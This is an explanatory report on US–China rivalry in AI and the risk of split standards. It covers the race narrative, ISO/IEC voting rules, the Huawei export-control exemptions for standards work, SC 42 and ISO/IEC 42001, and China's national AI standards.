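# US–China competition in AI and the risk of divided global standards

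## The race narrative, technology decoupling and how AI standards are made

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since the late 2010s both governments have treated it as a source of national power. Politicians and company executives often call the relationship a race. Race framing means describing AI as a contest that one country will win, and judging policies by whether they help win it. The rivalry also involves decoupling, the policy of deliberately cutting technology ties between two economies, such as trade in chips, research links and shared suppliers.

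Standards are one area where the United States and China still have to deal with each other. Both have reasons to agree on common specifications and tests, because companies that sell AI products across borders would rather build to one specification than two, and a dangerous failure of a very capable model might spread beyond the country that built it. A government that believes it is in a race also has reasons to hold back. The rival's engineers may learn something in the meetings, the rival's companies may profit from the result, and a safety rule may cause delays.

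### Where the race framing came from

Early accounts of the race tend to cite the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's translation, the plan states that AI "has become a new focus of international competition". China was to draw level with the advanced countries by 2020, achieve major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan ranked China second in the world in papers and patents, but acknowledged that the country still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also called for AI companies to take part in international standard-setting or lead it, and for standards to help Chinese products sell abroad.

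In the same year Vladimir Putin declared that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2019 that view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps*, published that year by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, set out the view at length. Its chairs wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the commission's final report, urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The commissioners thought the United States was still ahead on most indexes, but that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking it within a decade.

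They proposed "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors and a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies, rather than a full break. Severing ties between the two countries' researchers and markets, they warned, could be costly for Americans. They also wanted the United States and its allies to develop technology standards that reflect democratic values. An official could have cited the chapter to support either a ban on chip sales or a round of talks.

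### The dispute over the framing

Researchers warned early about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. In a real race, developers have an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict between states rises. Talk of a race could encourage the same behaviour before a race has begun. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would favour collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) built on their point, arguing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions, cooperation and dialogue between research groups less likely. Both papers use incentives to predict how governments and companies will behave, but give little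 indication of how strong the effect will be.

In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing the United States to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting geopolitical dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a claim quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the case at greater length. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the Chinese framing of AI differs from the Western one in important respects. Many prominent promoters of the story stand to gain from it through investment, looser regulation or political influence. On this account, the race to artificial general intelligence is mostly between American companies.

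The 2017 plan shows that Chinese leaders saw AI as a field of competition. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that China is not racing to build superintelligence, since its goals for 2030 concern research, industry and regulation. The argument from motive is weaker, because a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even if China is not racing now, its leaders may feel compelled to start once the American story of a race takes hold.

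The best argument for race framing is that advanced AI may bring real military and economic power, and the first state to have it may gain an irreversible lead, so it matters which state that is. This argument does not depend on Chinese intentions. NSCAI's commissioners emphasized which state would be first. Chinese technical progress troubled them on security grounds only because a single-party authoritarian government was in charge of it.

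*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) accepts much of this. It draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about competition over AI. When China won a game, the resulting system spread Chinese values. But the facilitators also worried that a state about to lose might launch a catastrophic attack before its rival's system came into use. Players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either government. Although the facilitators live in Britain and the United States and declare a strong commitment to Western values, they came to regard a Chinese win, under an agreement that protected Western autonomy, as far better than a global catastrophe. The games reflect what players believe about governments, so they are poor evidence about China. But the facilitators'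 view does show that someone can think it matters who leads and still oppose racing.

### Three kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" loosely in this debate, and much confusion comes from that.

A technical standard is a specification or procedure that a standards body has agreed and published. Auditors can check a product or an organisation against it, but following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Four bodies matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies as members, and they write AI standards jointly through a subcommittee called SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies, and governments represent its member states. The Institute of Electrical and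 Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association based in the United States, and engineers and companies join its working groups directly. The bodies' fields overlap, and a February circular from ISO (2026) listed newly proposed ISO, IEC and ITU projects together to encourage collaboration.

National rules are the laws, regulations and orders that bind people within one country. They may or may not refer to technical standards. Friendly countries also disagree about privacy and liability, so a difference between American and Chinese law does not prove that rivalry has caused a split.

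A shared safety standard is a test method, risk threshold, reporting duty or safeguard for advanced AI that developers in more than one country accept. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two governments or two companies could agree on one without a standards body, for example by agreeing to test whether models can help with biological weapons. Such an agreement can take much less time than an ISO standard. It is also more fragile, because it depends on trust and access to the models and has no voting rules or secretariat to keep it going after one side loses interest.

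### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC work from a common rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), the first to apply the same procedures across both organisations. In a letter to its committees, ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date the rulebook takes effect. The new edition also replaces the separate supplement for JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology that includes SC 42.

Each country takes part through its national body, which chooses its level of involvement in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. A P-member that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts taking part in the work, or that fails to vote on a required ballot, receives a reminder and can lose its status. A body that loses P-member status can still vote on the late drafts, as every national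 body can, but other members will have written the text by then.

A project starts with a proposal from a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations. The P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the P-members in favour must name experts to do the work, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members.

A working group then writes the draft. P-members appoint its experts, but the experts act "in a personal capacity", so engineers from Shenzhen and Seattle take part as specialists and do not cast national votes. Once the group reaches consensus, the draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues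 from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee hears sustained opposition and tries to resolve it, but such opposition is not a veto. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, for a 12-week vote. These bodies consult as widely as they can at home and base their votes on the comments they receive. Companies with a stake in the outcome can try to influence it at this stage. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of the P-members' votes and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If the experts then make technical changes, a final draft normally goes out for a six-week vote under the same two thresholds. If they make none, the standard goes straight to publication. A project that has not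 reached this final stage within 36 months lapses unless it gets one extension of up to a year.

Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft, with no abstentions. The draft passes if at least 20 of the 30 P-members vote in favour and no more than 10 of the 40 bodies vote against. Neither the United States nor China could block the other's project alone, because that would take eleven votes against.

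The rules are also meant to keep nationality out of the decision. Chairs, secretariats and project leaders must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. In the enquiry and final ballots, a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. A country that wanted to block a rival's project for political reasons would do best to try at the proposal ballot, where a "no" needs only a written justification and the secretariat may not judge whether that justification is valid.

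An ISO standard can take three years to develop, which is a long time in AI. Committees can move faster by publishing a Technical Specification, a document for subjects still under development. ISO's rules allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as they do not conflict with an existing international standard. Two camps could therefore each have their own specification while remaining in ISO.

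### Why a voluntary standard carries legal weight

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade exists to stop countries from using product rules as disguised protection. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory product rule, must use the relevant international standard "as a basis" if one exists or is close to completion. It may depart from the standard where that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. Locks (2023), a slide presentation on the agreement, lists parallel duties for national standards and for conformity assessment, which is the testing and certification of products. A regulation that follows the international standard for a recognised purpose is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country must rebut that presumption.

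If a government wants a robustness test for AI in imported medical scanners and ISO and IEC have already published one, the government has to start from it or be ready to explain why that test is inadequate. Whoever wrote the test has influenced regulation in countries where they have no vote, which shows what the Chinese planners' wish for companies to lead means in practice.

A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard is international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The agreement itself does not list approved standards bodies, but ISO and IEC designed their procedures to meet these principles. Openness means that the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination, so a group limited to allies would have trouble claiming the same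 legal standing for its standards.

For AI, the rule has two large gaps. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to software inside a car or a scanner than to a chatbot offered online. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* also includes "national security requirements" among the legitimate objectives, which could excuse many departures from the rule when two governments both regard AI as a security matter. The WTO therefore has to rely partly on persuasion, and in December 2025 it sent a deputy director-general, Jean-Marie Paugam, to an AI standards summit in Seoul to argue for standards that work across borders (WTO, 2025).

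### How rivalry could divide standards

Decoupling affects standards-making most directly through exclusion. A government can forbid its companies to transfer technology to a particular foreign firm, and cautious company lawyers may then tell their engineers to leave any meeting the firm attends. A standards body can also restrict a member's role. The draft standard then lacks the objections that the missing engineers would have raised, and their employers have less reason to follow the final version.

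Governments may instead set up rival standards bodies. A new body is weak evidence of a split, because the existing ones already overlap so much. A split begins when the new body writes different requirements for the same thing and countries choose between the two sets according to their alliances.

Testing practices can diverge even when the written standards stay the same. For example, American and Chinese laboratories might agree on one method for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, then stop sharing their results. Each would keep revising its tests, and after a year or two neither could tell whether a "high" score meant the same thing in both countries. Outsiders may find this hard to detect because there would be no vote or walkout to report.

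Countries can also drop safety rules to save time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result "Regulation Sacrifice" when officials and AI companies use national-security rhetoric to argue against regulation. Announcing a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after taking office that year, and ordered an action plan to sustain American dominance. Although politicians used the argument in these cases, China may not have been their reason for cutting regulation, since a government that disliked regulation would have had other grounds. If both countries dropped safety rules, their standards might not diverge, but they would have fewer safety rules to share.

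The last possibility is that everyone keeps taking part in the same standards bodies but judges proposals by nationality. This is hard to prove, because participants will phrase political objections in technical language if the rules require it. The evidence would have to come from voting patterns or from participants' own accounts. Each government's advisers have given the other side grounds for suspicion. The Chinese plan treats standards as an aid to exports, and NSCAI wants them to reflect democratic values.

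Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a company blacklist and a presidential summit:

1. Who was excluded? A legal ban counts, and so does a withdrawal by people who feared breaking one.
2. What was duplicated? Two bodies, two test programmes or two documents for one purpose cost money even when they agree.
3. Did the technical content diverge? This takes a comparison of the requirements themselves, since separate institutions can publish nearly identical texts.
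4. Was the damage repaired? A government can change a rule in weeks, while engineers who have moved their work elsewhere may take years to return, if they return at all.

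## Huawei's 2019 blacklisting and the standards committees

On 16 May 2019 the US government put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave reasons concerning Iran, not standards, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). It cited a 13-count indictment in which prosecutors accused Huawei of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence, and of deceiving the officials who enforce the sanctions.

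The bureau also listed 68 affiliates outside the United States because it believed Huawei would use them to evade the restrictions. Anyone who wanted to send these companies an item covered by the export rules now needed a licence, and the bureau's policy was to refuse applications by default. Officials from several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

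### How a conversation can be an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover technical knowledge as well as goods, whether that knowledge is shared in a drawing or aloud. IEEE (2019) warned its members that even an email or conversation with an employee of a listed company, in the United States or abroad, could count as a transfer, and that violations could bring large fines or prison.

Suppose an American engineer explains to a working group how an unpublished antenna design deals with interference, so that the group can decide whether to build the standard around it. If a Huawei engineer is in the group, the American's company may have exported technology to Huawei without a licence.

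Information that anyone can obtain and pass on is exempt, so whether participation was allowed depended largely on whether a meeting was open to the public. In August 2019 an advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) gave examples of prohibited activity, including taking part in a non-public working group or technical committee where members disclosed controlled technology.

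Companies also had trouble finding out who was taking part in meetings. Standards bodies identify the country a proposal comes from, but participants' employers are generally unknown, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later acknowledged. ISO's rule that experts act in a personal capacity was little help, since engineers can take what they learn back to their employers. A cautious company lawyer would therefore have advised engineers to say nothing or not attend.

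The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) took effect four days after the listing and restored the old rules for four purposes, including work with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards", the specifications for the fifth generation of mobile networks. This exemption did not cover committees working on other subjects, including AI. In August the bureau dropped the exemption, saying that existing rules already allowed enough, and published the advisory opinion at about the same time.

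### The IEEE ban on Huawei reviewers

The IEEE, which is incorporated in New York, had to decide quickly what its Huawei members could still do. *IEEE Standards Association Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity* (Muirhead, 2019), which the institute's general counsel circulated on 19 May, set ground rules for standards meetings. Other participants could discuss a listed company's proposals with it in public sessions and vote on them. The association left private conversations outside its rules and told people to consult their own lawyers.

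A separate statement of 22 May caused the uproar. It barred Huawei employees from editing the IEEE's journals and from peer review. The decision leaked on Chinese social media a week later, and leading Chinese scientists called it "anti-science", Meng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Zhang Haixia, a nanotechnology scientist at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE boards. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend work with the IEEE's communications society and advise its members not to submit papers to the institute, according to *Sixth Tone* (2019). The IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, reportedly said the restrictions violated the academic community's fundamental values.

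On 2 June the IEEE lifted the ban. *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019) told members that the institute had acted to protect them from legal risk and had since obtained clarification from the US government. Zhang said she would rejoin.

The ban covered publishing, though people often cite this episode as proof that the listing broke up standards work. It was easy to reverse because publishing is public by nature, but the same reasoning could not exempt closed technical meetings. Even under the revised statement, Huawei employees could join a technical mailing list only if it was open or had a public archive.

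### Five years of exemptions

The bureau needed three more rules to settle the matter, all concerning low-level technology. Most of this technology is either classed as EAR99, meaning it is subject to the export rules but not on the detailed control list, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Rule, with effective date | What companies could disclose | To whom | In which bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
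| Temporary licence, 20 May 2019 (5G clause dropped in August 2019) | Whatever 5G standards work required, on the terms that applied before the listing | Huawei and 68 affiliates | "Duly recognized" international bodies, such as the IEEE, ISO, ITU and the mobile-network group 3GPP |
| First standards rule, 18 June 2020 | Technology in the two low-level classes | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Voluntary consensus standards bodies, as a US government circular defines them |
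| Second standards rule, 9 September 2022 | The same, plus software in those classes and specified encryption technology and software | Organisations on the Entity List under its main legal provision | Any body, if the participants intend to publish the standard |
| Third standards rule, 18 July 2024 | The same as in 2022 | All parties under the bureau's end-user controls, on the Entity List or not | Any body, for a standard already published or intended for publication |

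The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2020 rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List*, also withdrew the advisory opinion of August 2019. Companies no longer had to work out whether a particular meeting was public enough. But the rule covered only Huawei, and other Chinese companies on the list could attend the same meetings. The bureau received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. All were broadly supportive, but most commenters said the uncertainty remained.

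The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) therefore stopped trying to define an acceptable standards body and defined the activity instead. The new exemption lifted only the licence requirement under one section of the regulations, although officials described it as covering everyone on the Entity List. Since June 2020, the bureau had added more than 400 organisations under other sections, so companies still had to check which section applied to each participant.

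The 2024 rule simplified this by exempting any disclosure that meets the conditions from the export regulations, whether or not the recipient is on the list. The bureau also extended the exemption to work on standards already published. One commenter had described "plugfests", confidential events where competing vendors connect unreleased products to see whether they work together. Much of the work on a standard happens at that stage. *Updated Commerce Rule Reinforces U.S. Leadership and Participation in Global Standards* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, presented the change as the removal of unnecessary barriers.

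### How strong the evidence of harm is

There is fairly good evidence that American companies held back from standards work. The bureau wrote in 2024 that companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because listed organisations other than Huawei were taking part. The bureau had little reason to exaggerate the damage done by its own rules. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly says that companies limited their participation because they feared breaking the law by accident in ordinary meetings, especially when Huawei attended.

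The bureau's account still rests heavily on what interested parties told it. Before the 2024 rule, it considered nine relevant comments, which it summarised without naming the commenters. Six said the controls were still discouraging American participation, even after being relaxed in 2022. One predicted that its legal department would forbid any meeting that a listed party might attend. Another said the 2022 rule had already reduced its compliance burden. Standards organisations and their members would naturally prefer fewer controls, and nobody in this exchange produced attendance figures from before and after the listing.

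It is even harder to show that groups moved abroad. The bureau wrote that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a "less than ideal place" for meetings, but gave no example of one that left. *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei*, a note on the 2020 rule by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that policymakers worried standards bodies were making their work "EAR-free", meaning not subject to the American export regulations. A body could do that by opening its meetings, which would do American companies little harm, or by keeping American technology out of them, which could do much more.

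Commenters warned that listed companies might develop competing standards, and the bureau agreed that fragmentation was a danger. Neither cited a specification that came out differently because an American engineer was missing. The listing kept some Americans quiet or absent for several years and may have changed some technical decisions, but it did not demonstrably produce two sets of standards.

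### The security case and the complaint

If Huawei evaded sanctions and hid it, as prosecutors alleged, the US government had good reason to review what American firms sold to the company, regardless of what happened in standards committees. There is also a reasonable case for extending the controls to conversations, because restricting blueprints would achieve little if engineers could still explain them.

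The complaint was that a licence requirement on American exporters could keep Americans from arguing against Huawei's proposals in international standards bodies, but could not remove Huawei from those bodies. The bureau wrote in 2020 that Huawei and its affiliates "continue to participate in many important international standards organizations". One commenter added that a large company on the list, once shut out, might not disclose security flaws it found in other firms' products.

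The complaint is the stronger argument on committees, and the bureau came to accept it. Officials concluded in 2022 that the danger of giving up American leadership in standards outweighed the risk of releasing low-level technology, and in 2024 that it "far outweighs" that risk. This does not undermine the listing itself, because the government could have kept Huawei from buying American components while exempting ordinary standards work from the start, as it tried to do for 5G.

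Rivalry motivated the 2022 rule as well as the blacklisting that had disrupted American participation in standards work. The bureau justified the rule by warning that other countries were "already racing to fill this vacuum" with their own leadership and standards. Officials used the race as a reason to send American engineers back into meetings with Chinese ones, although people in this debate usually cite it as a reason to avoid the other side.

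### Listed AI companies and laboratories

The same rules now matter for AI. The Commerce Department added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, three Chinese AI companies, to the Entity List in October 2019. In early 2025 it added Zhipu, which develops large language models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory. Separate controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China as a whole.

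Between June 2020 and September 2022, the exemptions explicitly allowed an American engineer in a closed AI working group to discuss low-level technology with Huawei, but gave no such permission for SenseTime. In 2022 the bureau asked for comments on whether the exemption was wide enough for the United States to keep taking part and leading in areas including AI.

Under the 2024 text, a company's listing does not prevent ordinary work with it on a published AI standard. An American expert can explain a method for measuring a model's error rate to a colleague from Zhipu if the technology is in one of the exempt classes and the group intends to publish. The exemption also covers the use of a standard after publication, including conformity assessment, so the two companies could discuss how to run the test. Company lawyers may remain more cautious than the law requires, particularly if they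 remember Huawei's 2019 blacklisting.

The exemption fits shared safety standards for frontier models less well. If an American developer and a listed Chinese laboratory wanted to agree on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they would have good reason to keep the questions secret. Published questions could guide attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. But the exemption applies only if they intend to publish a standard. Without it, the American company would need a licence to share any unpublished technology subject to the export rules, even technology in the lowest class.

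## The ISO/IEC subcommittee where both countries write AI standards

American and Chinese engineers kept writing AI standards together in SC 42 during the five years the US government spent adjusting its Huawei exemptions. JTC 1 created the subcommittee in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as its chair. ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and ANSI runs its secretariat.

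By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and was working on another 61. Much of the drafting happens in five working groups. An American convenor leads the group on data, and a Chinese convenor leads the one on computational approaches, which covers topics such as measuring a model's performance and training it efficiently. The groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness have Irish convenors, and the group on use cases has a Japanese one. Six more groups work jointly with other committees on subjects such as health, finance and functional safety.

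The members seldom disagree in public. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that resolutions at the October 2024 plenary in Versailles passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. But plenaries mostly deal with new projects, appointments and links to other committees, so members may still argue hard over the drafts.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

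SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. An advisory group began looking at the idea in October 2019 and the subcommittee approved a project plan a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It applies to how an organisation manages AI, just as ISO 9001 applies to how a company manages quality.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To meet the standard, it first decides which products and offices its management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Staff assess the software's risks and, separately, its possible effects on applicants and society, such as ranking older people lower. An annex lists 38 controls, including recording where training data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The company must state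 which controls it uses and justify leaving out the others. It must then keep records, audit itself, report the results to its managers and correct any problems.

A company seeking certification hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone itself. The body's auditors check the company's documents and readiness, then return to see whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what these auditors must know and how they should work, and accreditation bodies use it to check the certification bodies.

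A certificate is evidence that a company has a working procedure for finding and handling risks, but it is poor evidence that any particular model is safe, because the company decides how much risk to accept. The standard contains no maximum error rate and no test for dangerous capabilities. That probably made it easier for Americans and Chinese to agree on, since neither side had to accept the other's view of what an AI system should be allowed to do.

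### The Chinese mirror committee

National standards bodies usually have a domestic "mirror" committee that follows each international one. China's mirror committee for SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) provides its secretariat. The committee writes China's national AI standards and organises Chinese work in SC 42. SESEC, a project funded by European governments and standards bodies to follow Chinese standardisation, has produced two accounts of the committee's 2025 meetings.

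In July 2025 China's mirror committee had 602 member companies and 27 working groups, 12 of them formed the year before, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It had also registered 106 experts with SC 42. The working group on international standards aimed to adopt suitable ISO and IEC texts faster, turn Chinese standards into international ones, make more proposals and take leadership posts. The committee planned to push for other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

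By the next meeting, in December, the national plan had grown from 280 to 344 standards. The new priorities were protocols for AI agents, grades for how "intelligent" a phone or television is, and a model for scoring how far a company has adopted AI. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists three lines of work for 2026: standards for using AI in industry, test facilities for checking that Chinese software and chips work together, and continued leadership of projects in SC 42. The committee also wanted closer ties with foreign organisations, including ANSI.

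At the December meeting, however, Yang Lei of CESI said that China had long relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, and was now moving to a "closed-loop" system in which all of these would be domestic. Separate chips need not affect standards much, but separate testing methods could, because developers in the two countries would lose a common way to compare their models even if both countries kept attending SC 42.

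### The claim that China is capturing standards

American officials and commentators have worried for several years that China is taking over standards bodies, and the US government's AI plan of July 2025 made countering Chinese influence in them an official aim. To take over a body, China would need not just a large delegation but the ability to get its proposals through against the technical judgement of other members.

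The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found, from two decades of annual reports and archived webpages, that China's leadership posts in ISO (committee secretariats and working-group convenorships) rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023. Only two countries had more. China was a P-member of 465 ISO committees in 2005 and of 763 in 2024, more than any of the major Western powers. At IEC it had 15 secretariats in 2024, against 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States.

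Members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. China had fewer posts than its output of patents and scientific articles would predict, while European countries tended to have more. This comparison is rough because state subsidies may have inflated the Chinese patent figures. But the pattern looks more like a large economy catching up than a takeover, and the centre concluded that capture was not yet apparent.

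Those figures cover everything ISO and IEC do, from shipping containers to credit cards. In SC 42, China had 106 experts in mid-2025, about one in eight of the total. It had one of the five working-group convenors and none of the listed convenors of the joint groups. SESEC also lists the data group's convenor as Chinese, but SC 42's own list of officers shows an American in that post.

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, argued that the claim that China can capture these bodies rests on a misunderstanding of how they work. A country that wants to impose a bad standard has to get it passed and then get people to use it. Getting it passed is hard because the process depends on consensus among specialists. If all 49 P-members of SC 42 voted on an enquiry draft, China would need 32 others to agree. Any standard that passes is voluntary,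 so an industry that finds it useless can ignore it.

Sheehan and Feldgoise checked this against 15 submissions from American private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations, to the US standards agency NIST. One described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two others said the concern existed. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. The evidence is thin, as Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledged. Companies with business in China may have kept quiet, and others may have feared that a complaint would provoke a clumsy American response.

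There are also known abuses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. The worst problems seem to be in the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, where Chinese companies made 55% of contributions in 2021, up from 4% in 2002. Participants complain of dozens of weak Chinese proposals and loose procedures, and some American companies have left. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that China can pass a domestic standard through ITU-T and then require it at home as an "international" one, which disadvantages foreign firms and leaves them little basis to complain under WTO rules.

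Their argument is persuasive about passing a standard in ISO but less so about ignoring one afterwards, because WTO rules and European regulators can make a voluntary standard close to a legal duty. It therefore makes sense to watch the text closely, but Americans have to take part in the subcommittee to do so. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought shutting China out would do far more damage to the system than Chinese manipulation had done.

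### Posts, proposals and adopted content

In November 2026 China's market regulator, which oversees the country's standards administration, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) breaks the total into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat large Chinese figures like these as a measure of influence.

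SESEC's count from eleven months earlier is much smaller. By then, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five unfinished ones. New work may explain some of the gap, but the regulator counted projects across ISO and IEC, including unfinished ones. Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, one on data quality and one on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, one of which covers how people can keep control of automated AI systems. The other two are technical reports, which describe a subject and impose no requirements.

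A leadership post lets its holder influence the agenda and the pace of work, though the rules require convenors to set national positions aside. Proposing a standard brings more influence over content, because whoever writes the early draft often shapes the final text. But the Chinese government has paid companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, so the number of proposals partly reflects the subsidy. Chinese state media figures for January to August 2026, relayed in 24 Chasa's *От януари до август тази година Китай е ръководил изготвяне на 214*, include three counts that cannot be meaningfully added together: 288 new proposals in all fields, 214 standards developed under Chinese leadership and 14 new committee leadership roles.

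Adopted content is the best measure and the hardest to obtain, because someone would have to compare a Chinese draft with the published standard and then find out who uses it. Fu (2026) reports one example in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, said at the November press conference that European Union bodies had taken up the China-led data-quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. If so, Chinese drafting has influenced European practice through an ordinary ISO process. However, Fan represents the institute that organises China's standards work, and a technical reference carries less weight than a legal requirement.

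### China's two tracks

China's 2021 standards strategy called for 85% of national standards to match international ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought this unrealistic, and the United States Studies Centre noted that it was unclear in which direction the matching would go. China could adopt ISO texts or persuade ISO to adopt Chinese ones. In AI it is trying both, while writing many standards that match nothing abroad. SESEC's reports show how much the relationship varies:

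| Chinese standard | International counterpart | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| AI terminology; AI management systems | SC 42's terminology standard; ISO/IEC 42001 | China has adopted both |
| Risk management capability assessment (October 2025) | ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management | Draws on its account of the process, but adds a Chinese scheme for grading risk |
| Maturity model for companies using AI (in development in December 2025) | ISO/IEC 42001 | An earlier Chinese version referred to it |
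| Managing the risks of generative AI (proposed in December 2025) | ISO/IEC TS 25568, in development under Chinese leadership | Borrows the framework, with substantially different requirements |
| Three standards for large language models (December 2025) | None named | Support Chinese regulations on generative AI and synthetic media |

China is leading SC 42's Technical Specification on generative AI risk, which the regulator calls the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Alibaba Cloud employees who contribute to it were also the main drafters of the proposed Chinese standard. In December 2025 one of them told the mirror committee that the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China, and that the national text would differ too much to count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard before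 ISO finished, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

So the people writing the international text did not expect their own country to follow it closely. This may be because Chinese law requires things that SC 42 would never agree to, a simpler explanation than the bad faith an American critic might see. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold core socialist values and keep prohibited political content out of their answers. TC260, a separate national cybersecurity committee, writes the standards that put these duties into practice, including tests of whether a model refuses forbidden questions. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

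The Communist Party controlled the internet in China long before anyone spoke of an AI race, and it would want chatbots to obey the same rules even if American AI did not exist, so rivalry with the United States did not cause this part of the split. Competition had more to do with the desire to publish first and the plan for domestic testing methods. Foreign companies have limited access to the national track. Siemens was the only foreign firm to help write two of the three language-model standards.

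### Agent protocols outside the committees

An AI agent that books travel or searches a company's files needs a way to communicate with other software, and the industry settled on protocols for this within about two years rather than wait for ISO. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. A developer connects a small program, called an MCP server, to a database or another tool, and the server lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use the tool. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, released in April 2025, lets agents hand tasks to one another.

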